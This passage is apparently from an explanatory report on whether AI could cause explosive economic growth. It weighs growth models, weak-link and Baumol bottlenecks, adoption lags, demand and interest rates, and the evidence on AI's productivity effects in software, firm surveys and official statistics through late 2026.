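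These growth rates measure physical output, such as steel, machines and electricity, not GDP. GDP weights each product by its price, so a product that becomes very cheap contributes less and less to GDP growth, even if factories make far more of it. Binder deliberately doesn't convert the rates to GDP growth, so they can't be compared directly with the 18% from Korinek and Suh.

They also describe an economy with a very different mix of output from today's. Machinery makes up 1.1% of American output today but 17% in the fastest-growing mix, and construction would have to rise from about 5% to almost 20%. Binder estimates that overall production would take several years to double after AI became able to do all human work. Electricity generation would double in about four years, growing 19% a year, and then double again in another two. Prices of physical goods would rise at first, as investors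 outbid everyone else for machinery and builders.

Output could rise before capable robots exist if AI directed human workers, as in *AI 2027*. Forethought guesses that physical output might increase tenfold this way, because workers would be twice as productive, companies three times as well run, and manual workers twice as numerous. The threefold gain depends on AI raising every company to the level of today's best. But the best companies may also have better equipment, locations or products, which advice would not provide.

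All of this depends on AI controlling robots well. Binder argues that control is the main thing missing, because people have used remote-controlled machines for skilled physical work since the 1940s. That is a good reason to expect capable robots eventually, but they may come years after AI can do office work. Forethought notes that data on physical tasks is expensive to collect, and that companies would need years to build millions of robots even with a perfect design. Binder also says current AI is not close to doing everything people can.

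Binder concludes in *The AI Industrial Explosion* that anyone who predicts slow growth is implicitly predicting that full automation won't happen. This is mostly right in the long run, but over the next ten years growth could also stay low because full automation comes late in the period or because the new factories take time to build.

### Land, ores and energy

Korinek and Suh show that even if machines can do all the work, growth eventually stops if production needs something in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, and technology doesn't improve. Extra machines run into diminishing returns again, this time because the fixed resource is scarce.

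Trammell and Korinek reply that even slow technological progress would be enough to prevent this. In their model, long-run growth is

*g* = *g*_A / (1 − *a*),

where *g*_A is the growth of technology and *a* is the share of income earned by things that people can make more of. Today that is capital, with about a third of income, so 1% technological progress produces 1.5% growth. Natural resources earn less than 5% of income. If machines did everything else, *a* would be 95%, and the same 1% of progress would produce growth of 20%.

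This assumes that the share of income going to resources stays at 5%. If producers could not find substitutes for some mineral, its price would climb as the economy grew, and the mineral would become the new limit on growth. Trammell and Korinek think this is unlikely in the foreseeable future. Many "rare" metals are common at low concentrations, and sunlight delivers more than 5,000 times as much energy to the Earth's surface as people use.

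Sunlight is abundant, but using it for power requires building solar panels first. Binder estimates in *The AI Industrial Explosion* that building an economy four times as large would use up most of the remaining oil. With plants staffed day and night, switching entirely to solar or nuclear power would cut growth from 120% a year to about 60%, before the deductions for delays and consumption. Resource limits are therefore a reason to lower the most extreme figures, but a weak reason to rule out explosive growth.

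### The argument from history

Growth of 30% a year would be unprecedented, as 3% once was. In the data Davidson uses, growth in world output first exceeded 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. The second tenfold increase took much less time than the first, so a third might follow within decades.

Extending this trend gives absurd results. Davidson reports that a power law fits the record since 10,000 BCE well but reaches infinite output in 2047. On this curve, the growth rate is inversely proportional to the number of years left until 2047. A rate of 0.3% in 1400, with 647 years left, therefore implies about 9% today, with 21 years left. Actual world growth is about 3% and has not accelerated for a century. Davidson attributes this to falling birth rates, so the historical argument now depends on AI taking over the role that growing populations once had.

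In a review of Davidson's work, the economist Benjamin Jones objected to comparing growth rates by their ratios. Growth was close to zero for most of history, and the ratio depends heavily on how close. If the earlier rate was 0.03% instead of 0.3%, growth has risen 100-fold, and the same logic would make 300% growth seem possible. The difference between the rates is much more certain. Growth has risen by about three percentage points, and never by anything like thirty. Jones also pointed out that 30% growth would make people about 700 times richer in 25 years, whereas Americans today are, by his estimate, about 100 times richer than people living at bare subsistence.

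Davidson agreed that the ratio is sensitive to the starting point and therefore gave the argument less weight. But an economist in 1600 could have used Jones's reasoning to wrongly dismiss the possibility of 3% growth, because until then growth had risen by only a fraction of a percentage point.

The reply is a reason not to treat three points as an upper limit, but it gives little support to explosive growth by 2035, because the last tenfold increase took about 500 years. Jones found a decade of 30% growth more plausible than a longer period, but still doubted that AI could cause it. The models assume that adding machines can increase the output of every task. Jones expected this to fail for many tasks, including some that machines can already do. For example, self-driving cars could replace every driver without getting anyone across town faster.

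## What holds growth back: weak links, adoption and demand

Benjamin Jones's doubt about self-driving cars applies more widely: AI can do a task perfectly and still add little to output if something else sets the pace. Moll and Imas have turned objections of this kind into a list. They accept that a textbook growth model can produce an explosion once capital replaces labor. In their view, though, double-digit growth in the next 10 to 15 years needs five assumptions to hold at once:

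1. Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on what AI has automated.
3. The extra output finds buyers, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much economic value.
5. AI automates research, and technology improves explosively.

The argument depends heavily on all five being necessary. If each had a 70% chance of holding, independently of the others, the chance of all five holding would be only about 17%. If just a particular three were needed, it would be about 34%.

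### If half of all tasks became free

Software accounts for about 2% of American GDP. If it became free and unlimited, Americans would be only about 2% richer because everything else would still be scarce, according to a talk by Charles Jones reproduced in survival8's *AI And Our Economic Future* (2026). In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones calls the tasks that stay scarce "weak links."

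Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, combine tasks into total output with a standard formula:

*Y* = (Σ *y*ᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)).

Here *y*ᵢ is the amount of task *i*, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. When one task becomes 1% cheaper relative to another, buyers use about σ% more of it relative to the other. With σ below 1, even if every task but one became unlimited, output could not exceed the amount of that one task.

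Suppose people do all the work today, spread evenly over many equally important tasks, and machines then make half of the tasks free. The workers who did them move to the other half, which doubles the labor on each remaining task. Firms can also use the free tasks lavishly to save on the scarce ones, as far as σ allows. If machines take over a share *β* of tasks, the two effects together multiply output by

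(1/(1−*β*))^(1/(1−σ)).

With σ at 0.5, output rises fourfold, which is growth of 15% a year if it takes ten years and 7% if it takes twenty. With σ near 0, firms need the tasks in fixed proportions, so the only gain comes from moving workers. Output then doubles, which is growth of 7% a year over ten years or 3.5% over twenty.

| Tasks that become free | Output, σ near 0 | Output, σ = 0.3 | Output, σ = 0.5 |
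|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 2.7 times | 4 times |
| 75% | 4 times | 7.2 times | 16 times |
| 80% | 5 times | 10 times | 25 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 27 times | 100 times |

Weak links limit how high output can rise, and the growth rate depends on how fast the economy approaches that limit. Suppose humans always had to do a fifth of all tasks. With an elasticity of substitution between tasks of σ = 0.3, output could still rise tenfold, which would take almost nine years at 30% growth a year. Such tasks are therefore a strong argument that explosive growth can't continue forever, but a weak argument that it can't last a decade.

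The calculation assumes that every displaced worker moves to the remaining tasks, and this assumption can matter more than the exact value of σ. If displaced workers all stayed idle, the exponent would be σ/(1−σ). At σ = 0.2, making half of all tasks free would then raise output by 19% instead of multiplying it by 2.4. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports the same 19% from an illustration by Charles Jones, in which AI replaces all cognitive labor, which makes up half of the economy's inputs.

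### Baumol's cost disease

In the 1960s the economist William Baumol pointed out that a string quartet takes as many players and minutes to perform as it did when it was written. Musicians' pay still has to keep up with pay in other jobs, or they would leave. Concerts therefore become more expensive relative to factory goods, which take less labor every year. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease.

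FAI's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), an essay from an American think tank, gives a more everyday example. Baristas in Washington earned over $17 an hour, while the average wage in India was $2 to $3. Washington's baristas earn more because their employers have to compete for workers with far more productive industries, not because they pour coffee many times faster.

Baumol's cost disease slows growth because GDP growth weights the growth of each kind of output by its share of spending. Suppose half of spending goes to automated goods, whose output grows 30% a year, and half to human services, whose output grows 2%. GDP then grows 16%. But as automated goods get cheaper, their share of spending falls. Once it reaches a fifth, GDP grows only 7.6%, even though the output of automated goods still grows 30% a year.

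This is why Moll and Imas's list includes continued spending on what AI automates. Spending could instead shift toward messy jobs that are hard to automate, services that people want from other people, or goods that need scarce materials. Aghion, Jones and Jones showed in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* that even with nearly complete automation, growth can stay steady and workers can keep a large share of income, because the automated part of the economy keeps shrinking as a share of GDP.

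Computers have followed this pattern. By Jones and Tonetti's figures, a chip now has 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. Yet the share of business income that goes to the owners of computers fell from about 4.3% at the end of the 1990s to 3.0%.

### How strong the links are

Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3, lower than the 0.5 in the Anthropic model and the 0.6 in GATE. They support this with studies of how easily capital as a whole replaces labor as a whole, most of which found an elasticity between 0.3 and 0.7. The figure for single tasks should be lower, because the studies' estimates also include the effect of firms handing new tasks to machines.

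This is good evidence that σ is below 1, but it doesn't establish a precise value. The studies and the computer figures both come from decades when machines took over work gradually. The falling income share of computers shows that more computing could not make up for the tasks computers didn't do, but not how many of those tasks AI will take over.

Jones and Tonetti's historical analysis suggests that the number of tasks machines take over matters most for growth. They find that machines have improved at their tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If machines had kept improving after 1950 but taken over no new tasks, TFP growth in American business up to 2023 would have been 87% lower.

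They then run their model forward. Automation produces ideas, and ideas lead to more automation, so growth accelerates in every version. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry did, income becomes infinite around 2060. (These figures come from a March 2026 draft, which warns that its numbers may change. Jones and Tonetti released a newer version in November.)

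The fast version has a distant end date, but growth in it reaches 13% by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post responding to the paper. So even a model built around weak links produces double-digit growth within Moll and Imas's 15 years, but only if nursing and construction automate as fast as chipmaking, starting now. Charles Jones considers this assumption too aggressive and the historical pattern probably not aggressive enough.

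Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the wider dispute to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks. But σ is low in both versions of these simulations, and the gap between 2.5% growth and infinite income comes from the assumed pace of automation.

### Outrunning the weak links

Davidson and colleagues' reply to the weak-link argument is that an economy can escape its bottlenecks by automating new tasks fast enough. The formula above shows how fast. If machines take over a fraction *x* of the remaining human tasks each year, output per worker grows by about *x*/(1−σ). (The machines need not be free, as long as labor's share of income stays constant.)

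| Growth per year | Remaining tasks automated each year, σ = 0.3 | Years to automate half of them | Remaining tasks automated each year, σ = 0.5 | Years to automate half of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.4% | 50 | 1.0% | 70 |
| 4.5% | 3.0% | 22 | 2.2% | 31 |
| 10% | 6.5% | 10 | 4.7% | 15 |
| 15% | 9.3% | 7 | 6.7% | 10 |
| 30% | 16.8% | 4 | 12.3% | 5 |

Jones and Tonetti's accounts imply that machines have taken over roughly 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year since 1950. At the same σ of 0.3, 10% growth would need about four times that pace, and 30% growth about ten times. The historical figure is rough because they measured automation by asking ChatGPT's research tool which tasks machines had taken over and when, a measurement they call "heroic."

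In Anthropic's extreme scenario, AI takes over 27% of workers' tasks in three and a half years, or almost 9% of the remaining tasks each year, which is about five times the historical pace. AI that can write, program and analyze might automate office work this fast, but sustaining that pace through the 2030s would also require robots. The forecasts differ mainly on when robots will arrive. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30% growth by 2040 because it expects automation to come earlier than Jones and Tonetti assume.

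The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo offers a theoretical version of the same reply in the 2025 paper *We Won't Be Missed*, which Bara (2025) summarizes in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*. Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if unlimited growth in output requires that work to expand or become ever more valuable. If AI can do any task given enough computing power, it eventually does all bottleneck work, so weak links delay growth in this model but cannot stop it. Wages settle at the cost of the computing that could replace a worker, and labor's share of income falls toward zero.

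Bara changes one assumption, so that machines need vastly more computing power for physical work than for cognitive work, or cannot do some physical work at all. In an economy where each kind of work counts for half and people still do all the physical work, computing power that grows 20% a year adds 10% a year to output. This example sets σ at 1, but if σ were below 1, an ever larger share of spending would go to physical work, and growth would fall back toward the rate at which physical workers become more productive.

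The reply therefore works in theory, so the debate becomes about how soon growth could speed up. Charles Jones accepts that growth could exceed 5% a year once AI has automated nearly all the weak links, but he expects that to take decades.

### How long earlier technologies took to spread

Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but electricity didn't bring large productivity gains until the 1920s. In a steam-powered factory, one central shaft drove every machine. Replacing the steam engine with a large electric motor changed little. The gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work. Computers also took a long time to raise productivity. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and productivity growth didn't pick up until the mid-1990s.

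Part of the delay arises because countries add new capital slowly. InvestorDaily's *Experts question impact of AI on productivity amid global growth concerns* reports that a country's annual investment is small compared with the buildings and equipment it already has. If the capital stock is worth 3.5 years of output and a fifth of output is invested each year, new capital amounts to less than 6% of the stock annually, and installing as much capital as already exists takes more than 17 years.

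A delay can turn a large gain into moderate annual growth. If the fourfold rise in output from the weak-link example took 40 years, roughly the time between Edison's power station and the factories of the 1920s, growth would average 3.5% a year.

Productivity may even fall at first. Suppose a firm has 100 workers and moves five of them from production to redesigning its procedures around AI. Output falls 5%, from 100 units to 95, and so does measured productivity, because statisticians mostly don't count the new procedures as an investment. If output later rises to 110, measured productivity will be up 16% from the low point, although the true gain over the starting level is 10%. Economists call this dip and recovery a productivity J-curve.

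In *Monetary Policy During Technological Transformation*, Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan (2026) consider recent American data consistent with the start of such a curve, since AI investment has surged while TFP growth has stayed near its historical average. But the data would look the same if the investment never raised productivity. According to the IMF's *AI Can Lift Global Growth* (2026), national accounts make the data harder to interpret because they count the full cost of data centers as output right away but often treat the cost of training models and preparing data as an ordinary business expense.

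### Will AI spread faster?

Electricity needed power stations, wires and new factories, whereas AI reaches most users through phones and computers they already own, and a firm can subscribe in minutes. Pictet's *Surveying forecasts of AI's economic effects* estimates that about 40% of Americans used generative AI two years after ChatGPT's launch, twice the share that used the internet at a similar stage. AI can also help firms adopt it, by writing the software that connects it to their records or explaining new procedures to staff.

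AI use can spread much faster than gains in output. An employee who drafts emails with a chatbot counts as a user even if the company otherwise works as before. A bank that wants AI to approve loans has to decide who checks the decisions, what data the system may see and who pays for mistakes. In medicine and law, the rules often require a licensed person to sign off. A faster model does little to shorten these steps.

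Radiology shows how long the gap between a technical advance and its economic effects can last. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would read scans better within five years. Charles Jones thinks Hinton was largely right about the technology. But the United States has more radiologists than it did in 2016, and they earn more. Radiologists also advise surgeons, talk to other doctors and check the hardest scans. When AI speeds up the rest of their work, the time they spend on these tasks becomes more valuable. Self-driving cars can replace the whole job of a taxi driver, but by Jones's account they were still rare outside the San Francisco area in mid-2026, more than twenty years after a car first completed the desert race that started the field.

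EconoTimes' *AI's Economic Impact May Turn on Two Capability Thresholds* (2026) reports a related argument by Alex Imas and co-authors. They argue that the timing of AI's effects may depend on when it becomes competent at individual tasks and when it can coordinate work within firms. If AI can manage a whole process, a new company can build itself around AI from the start, and its older competitors must adapt or lose customers. Reorganization would then take less time than it did with electricity, when human managers had to discover how to do it, so the history of electricity might be a misleading guide.

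AI will therefore probably spread faster than electricity did. But for double-digit growth by 2035, the economy would have to complete about four decades of reorganization in one, in hospitals and construction as well as in software. Of the assumptions Moll and Imas list, such growth depends most on fast automation across most of the economy.

### Who buys the output?

Every dollar of output is also a dollar of income for someone, so when wages fall as a share of the economy, capital owners' share rises by the same amount. If most income goes to capital owners, workers may not be able to afford what the machines produce. But in Anthropic's extreme scenario, workers as a group earn about as much as they would have without AI, so their spending need not fall. Whether demand keeps up with production depends on what the owners do with the extra output.

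Owners could buy more for themselves, but even a very rich person has only 24 hours a day to enjoy things. FAI's essay gives the example of the comedian Jay Leno, who has more cars than anyone could drive regularly. Owners could instead buy more machines, but the essay argues that if they spent all their income this way, production would outstrip consumption and profits would collapse.

Rungcharoenkitkul (2026), in *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks*, a Bank for International Settlements working paper, links weak consumer demand to innovation. Large-scale automation raises the share of output that goes into investment. This shrinks the consumer market, which may reduce the reward for developing better AI.

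Consumption can shrink as a share of output and still grow in total. Korinek and Suh's 18% growth requires people to save 56% of output, which leaves 44% for consumption instead of the usual 80% or so. If saving rose that far at once and output then grew 18% a year, consumption would regain its old level in less than four years and keep growing. The objection is therefore strongest at the start of a boom, when companies must invest heavily before their customers are any richer. A sudden fall in demand could also cause a recession, but governments and central banks can respond with direct payments or lower interest rates. Growth can continue even if workers are no longer the main buyers, as long as others buy or invest.

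### Saving and interest rates

People who expect to be much richer soon have little reason to save now, so borrowers must offer them more. A standard formula for the interest rate that persuades them is

*r* = *ρ* + *η* × *g*,

where *ρ* is impatience, *η* is reluctance to let consumption rise steeply and *g* is growth in consumption. With Korinek and Suh's values of 0.04 and 2, the rate is 8% when consumption grows 2% a year and 40% when it grows 18%.

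High interest rates would not necessarily stop the boom, because new machines in the model also earn 40%. But they would discourage investment in anything slow to build. If a company pays for a power plant today and it opens in five years, the finished plant must be worth about 1.5 times its cost to break even at 8% interest, and 5.4 times at 40%. Investors would favor chips over power plants and mines, even though a growing stock of chips needs both.

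How much people save can matter as much as the technology. EconoTimes' *Economist's Automation Model Puts Annual Growth at 11.7% or 2.2%* (2026) describes a model by Jesús Fernández-Villaverde of the University of Pennsylvania in which the two growth rates differ only because of how saving responds to automation. Investors may also demand higher returns for taking risks. In a model by Jessica and Jonathan Wachter, an AI boom raises the safe interest rate by about half a percentage point and the extra return investors require on shares by about three points.

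Higher rates have not yet deterred borrowers. Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan examined loans by large American banks from 2023 onward. Credit for investment grew about 6% more for firms in industries that supply the AI buildout than for the same banks' other borrowers, although the suppliers' interest rates rose 0.4 percentage points more. This shows that AI investment can continue despite a small rise in rates, but we can infer little from it about what would happen if rates reached 40%.

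### Cyberattacks and automated research

Weak links also make an economy fragile, because breaking one of them can stop everything that depends on it. Charles Jones warns that AI's harms may therefore come sooner than its benefits. An AI that is superhuman at programming could help someone attack the financial system long before AI has automated enough work to speed up growth.

To slow growth much, however, attacks would have to do very large damage or happen repeatedly. An attack that permanently lowered output by 5% would reduce average growth over ten years by about half a percentage point, so an economy on course to grow 15% a year would still average more than 14%. Fear of attacks could reduce growth more, if it led governments or companies to keep AI out of banks, power grids and hospitals.

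Very fast growth doesn't strictly require explosive progress in research either. Growth still reaches 18% in Korinek and Suh's model, where technology stays fixed, and new ideas add almost nothing to the 15% growth in Anthropic's extreme scenario. Research matters more for how long such growth could last.

Weak links also limit research. EconoTimes reports that in scenarios by Imas and co-authors where AI does all nonphysical research work, output gains range from a doubling in some sciences to a 15-fold rise in computer science and statistics. AI may also lead companies to choose less ambitious projects. In the model in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026), AI first encourages firms to combine distant ideas, but beyond some level of automation, competitors overtake each invention so quickly that firms go back to small improvements.

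Moll and Imas's list is therefore stricter than it needs to be. Double-digit growth requires fast and broad automation, continued spending on what AI produces, and enough investment. It could happen without explosive research and despite some serious cyberattacks. Each of the three conditions also makes the others more likely, since fast automation raises the return on investment and can spread to the services that people would otherwise switch to.

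### The case for 4 to 5%

Moll and Imas call growth of 4 to 5% a year over the next 10 to 15 years a more reasonable baseline. They don't derive it from a model, and they stress that the uncertainty is enormous. They start from the level of output and point out that growth of 4.7% a year would already double it in 15 years. They suggest that people may expect much more because they see AI transform their own work and assume that the rest of the economy will follow. They also mention wishful thinking and the appeal of elegant growth models as possible reasons.

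Moll and Imas's baseline is about double the median economist's forecast of 2.5%. At σ = 0.3, it requires automating 3% of the remaining human tasks every year, nearly twice the pace since 1950. Anyone who expects AI to resemble earlier technologies should find even 4% too high.

AI optimists can reply that intuition about levels is a poor guide because it comes from 150 years of 2% growth, just as a software engineer's intuition comes from watching AI write code.

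Another reply is that growth will speed up gradually, as Moll and Imas themselves expect. An economy that grew 2% a year for ten years and then 10.4% a year for five would be twice as rich after 15 years, so that outcome is compatible with double-digit growth from the late 2030s. The level test is a better argument against such growth before 2035, because an economy that grows 10% a year from 2030 would be more than four times as rich by 2045.

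## What AI had done to productivity by late 2026

Researchers have measured AI's effect on programming more closely than its effect on any other work. Some programmers now produce more than twice as much code as before, but the output of finished software has risen much less, and the gain is barely visible in national statistics.

### Trials of single tasks

The cleanest evidence comes from trials in which some workers get AI and others don't. Acemoglu's forecast uses two early trials, one on customer service and one on business writing. Other trials involved programmers.

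| Work | Design | Sample | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | Gradual introduction at one company | About 5,000 agents | 14% more problems solved per hour |
| Business writing | Online experiment with random assignment | About 450 professionals | 40% less time |
| Programming at large companies | Three randomized trials | 4,867 developers | 26% more tasks completed |
| Programming on familiar open-source software | AI allowed or forbidden at random for each task | 16 developers, 246 tasks | 19% more time |

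The 26% comes from *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, which pools trials that companies ran with their own staff. A random subset of developers got an assistant that suggested how to complete the code they were typing. The standard error is 10.3 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 46%. Less experienced developers used the assistant more and gained more from it. New customer service agents also gained far more than experienced ones.

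METR ran the trial in the last row in early 2025. The blog post *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved* recounts that the participating developers knew their software well and took longer with AI, yet believed it had made them faster. METR's later estimates were not reliable enough to show how much newer tools help. Such trials are becoming harder to run because some of the work has to be done without AI, and developers who depend on it may refuse to take part or withhold the tasks where it helps most.

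All four trials predate agents that can work alone for hours, so their averages are a poor guide to the tools of late 2026. METR's finding that people misjudge their own time savings is still useful, because much of the evidence from firms relies on people's own estimates.

### From code to software that people use

In mid-2025 a mid-sized company that was already keen on AI committed to doubling the number of pull requests each engineer completed. A pull request is a proposed code change, which colleagues usually review before it becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at the company. By April 2026 output per developer was 2.09 times its level before the target. The share of changes later reversed did not rise, so the additional code was not obviously worse.

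But a pull request can correct a typo or add a whole feature, and the company had set a target for the number of pull requests. Engineers could have moved closer to the target just by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The study also covers only one company, so it can't show how much output would have grown without the target.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) linked the activity of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, to records of their AI use. It compared the number of commits, which are saved batches of changes, between developers who adopted a tool and similar ones who had not. Tools that complete code raised commits by 40%. Agents that work interactively with a programmer brought the total gain to 140%, and autonomous agents brought it to 180%.

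The gain shrinks at each later stage of software development. MIT Sloan, where Demirer teaches, reports 50% more projects and 30% more releases. Quartz (2026) reports 20% more releases and says the latest tools produced 741% more lines of code.

| Stage | Increase with AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 741% |
| Commits | Up to 180% |
| Projects | 50% |
| Releases | 20–30% |
| Total use of apps | None found |

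The last row covers four app marketplaces as a whole, where Demirer and colleagues found a moderate increase in new apps but no increase in app use. They attribute this pattern to the work people still do between writing code and releasing a product. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort is 0.25, slightly below the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti assume for tasks across the economy. These results are evidence of a weak link in software, an industry where AI is unusually capable.

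The estimated effect on GDP depends heavily on the stage at which output is measured. Software is about 2% of the economy, so if every developer produced 2.8 times as much with the same effort, Hulten's theorem would imply a TFP gain of about 0.02 × ln 2.8, or 2%. If output is measured by releases, the multiple is 1.3 and the gain is 0.02 × ln 1.3, or 0.5%.

App use, which would imply a gain near zero, is too harsh a test. People have limited time for apps, so better ones may replace worse ones without raising total use, and companies write a lot of software for their own use. Releases may also catch up later, since products begun with autonomous agents in early 2026 might not have been ready when the researchers counted.

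### What executives report

Executives outside the technology industry also report gains. In *AI, Productivity, and Work*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed leaders of typical American firms. These leaders credited AI with higher productivity and expected more, especially in finance and high-skill services. The measured gains were smaller than the perceived ones, the same kind of gap that METR found among programmers.

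The gains executives reported seem to come mainly from innovation and higher demand, and less from cutting costs. Task-based forecasts count only cost savings, so they would miss the gain when a firm uses AI to design a better product. But some of the reported gains cancel out across the economy, because a firm that uses AI to win customers from a competitor raises its own sales without raising GDP.

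### How widely people use AI

Estimates of AI adoption vary widely depending on who is surveyed. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares several American surveys, and the Census Bureau's has the lowest figure. Gowder reports that even in that survey, over 20% of firms expected to use AI in the first half of 2026. The American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence* reports a much higher figure from a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries.

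| Survey | Period | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | End of 2025 | Firms that use AI | 18% |
| Census Bureau, weighted by employment | Late 2025 | Workers whose firm uses AI | 32% |
| Real-Time Population Survey | November 2025 | People who use generative AI for work | 41% |
| Four-country executive survey | November 2025 to January 2026 | Businesses that use AI | 69% |

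Most firms are small, and small firms adopt AI less often, which lowers the first figure. Weighting by employment nearly doubles it. The third figure can be higher still because employees use chatbots that their employers don't report. The executive survey probably reaches larger companies, and an executive may count a single pilot project as use.

None of these surveys measures how much of a firm's work involves AI. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve staff, finds that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. This fits the Anthropic model's starting point, in which people did about 1.4% of the economy's work with AI in mid-2026.

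That starting point implies a very small effect on the whole economy. With the lowest starting value for the gain per task, the model's formula gives

0.6 × 0.14 × 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.0025,

or 0.25%. The highest starting value gives about 0.4%. These figures are for the level of TFP, so the contribution to growth in any one year is smaller.

### The official figures

American labor productivity rose by 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. That is close to its average since the Second World War. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) puts growth in that quarter alone at an annual rate of 3.6%, but at only 0.3% in manufacturing.

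GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the same quarter, up from 2.2% in the second quarter, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Output rose by about 1.1% during the quarter, which would compound to 4.3% if the economy kept up that pace for a full year. The bureau's first estimate of the annual rate was 3.4%. The productivity figure came out before the revision, so the higher GDP figure will probably raise it too.

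One quarter of 4.3% growth is good but not unusual. Growth has averaged 3.1% since 1947, according to Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026), and it varies widely from quarter to quarter. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, charts rates of 0.1% in early 2025, 4% in the next quarter and 0.2% at the end of that year. Brown links the upward revision to stronger consumer spending and to business investment in software and the AI buildout.

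Productivity growth has picked up in recent years, but Carollo and colleagues think the causes probably predate the spread of generative AI, and that AI's own effect on aggregate productivity has been small so far. They did most of this analysis in June 2026, before the strong third quarter, but a single quarter would hardly change it. They still expect AI to have large and lasting effects on productivity eventually. Fortune (2026) reports that Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, has said of AI what Robert Solow said of computers, that it can be seen everywhere except in the productivity statistics.

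### Why data centers are not productivity gains

GDP includes the full cost of a new data center as investment when companies build it, even if nobody ever uses it. A productivity gain from AI, by contrast, means that a hospital, bank or software company produces more with the same workers and equipment.

Even counted only as spending, the AI boom adds less to GDP than its size suggests. Suppose a company spends $100 million on an American data center, including $75 million on imported equipment such as chips. Investment rises by $100 million, but statisticians subtract the imports because they were produced abroad, so American GDP rises by $25 million.

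Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, uses the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate that the data center buildout had raised GDP by about 0.3% in total. Companies were spending about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP, on data centers and the equipment in them. By the third quarter of 2026, this spending exceeded its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP, and imported equipment made up about one percentage point of the excess.

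Rising share prices bring the total to about 0.6%, because people whose shares gain value spend more. That averages less than 0.3 percentage points of growth a year since the boom began in mid-2024. The gain from share prices depends on what investors expect AI to earn, so it could disappear without any change in how well AI works. In Furman's model, if the buildout and the stock gains both ended, growth would be about half a percentage point lower the following year.

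The simulation also accounts for the other investment that the boom displaces. The economy was already near full employment, so extra demand pushes up interest rates, which discourages investment in areas such as housing. Investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centers has in fact fallen, from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%, though Furman does not attribute the whole decline to AI.

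A much more dramatic figure circulated a year earlier, when Furman removed data centers and information-processing technology from GDP growth in early 2025 and found almost no growth left (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half*). His calculation shows where spending rose, but not how the economy would have grown without the boom, because imports would also have been lower and some of the money and workers would have gone elsewhere. The 2026 simulation is better suited to that question, although it relies on a single model and on an assumption that companies import 75% of the additional investment.

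The simulation leaves out productivity gains from using AI. Furman believes such gains are beginning to appear, but calls the signs "debatable and not large." A strong quarter for productivity during an investment boom is hard to interpret because, when demand rises quickly, firms often get more work out of their existing staff before hiring. Measured productivity can therefore rise even if AI has not changed how people work.

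### What GDP misses

Some benefits of AI never appear in GDP. Free chatbots add to GDP mainly through what companies spend to provide them, regardless of their value to users. Household use can even lower GDP. If someone uses AI to draft a simple contract instead of paying a lawyer $500, they may be better off, but GDP falls by $500 unless the lawyer finds other work.

Not every error goes in the same direction.

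| What happens | How measured growth compares with the gain to people |
|---|---|
| People use a free chatbot for tutoring or advice | Too low |
| Households do with AI what they used to pay for | Too low, and GDP may fall |
| An AI model improves but its subscription price stays the same | Too low, unless the price index adjusts for quality |
| A company replaces helpful phone staff with a poor chatbot at the same price | Too high |
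| Firms reorganize around AI, and statisticians don't count the effort as investment | Too low at first, too high later |
| Firms pay for protection against AI-driven cyberattacks | Too high |

So far, the missing benefits are probably larger than the missing harms. *What the AI boom is doing for Americans* (Smith, 2026) cites studies that found large gains to consumers from online shopping and to households from good internet access. Useful chatbots could well bring similar gains.

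These gains would have to be enormous to hide a boom as large as those in the fast scenarios. If true growth were 10% and the statistics recorded 2%, the economy would be producing about $2.7 trillion of unrecorded benefits after one year, or roughly $10,000 for every American adult. The second year would have to add at least as much again. Free tutoring and advice are valuable, but hardly worth that much. The scenarios also project GDP growth specifically, so benefits outside GDP could make people better off without making those projections correct.

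### Can the data tell slow scenarios from fast ones?

Almost all of the difference between Anthropic's three scenarios comes after 2027. Korinek and colleagues point out that the muted labor market data so far would fit either a modest scenario or the beginning of an extreme one.

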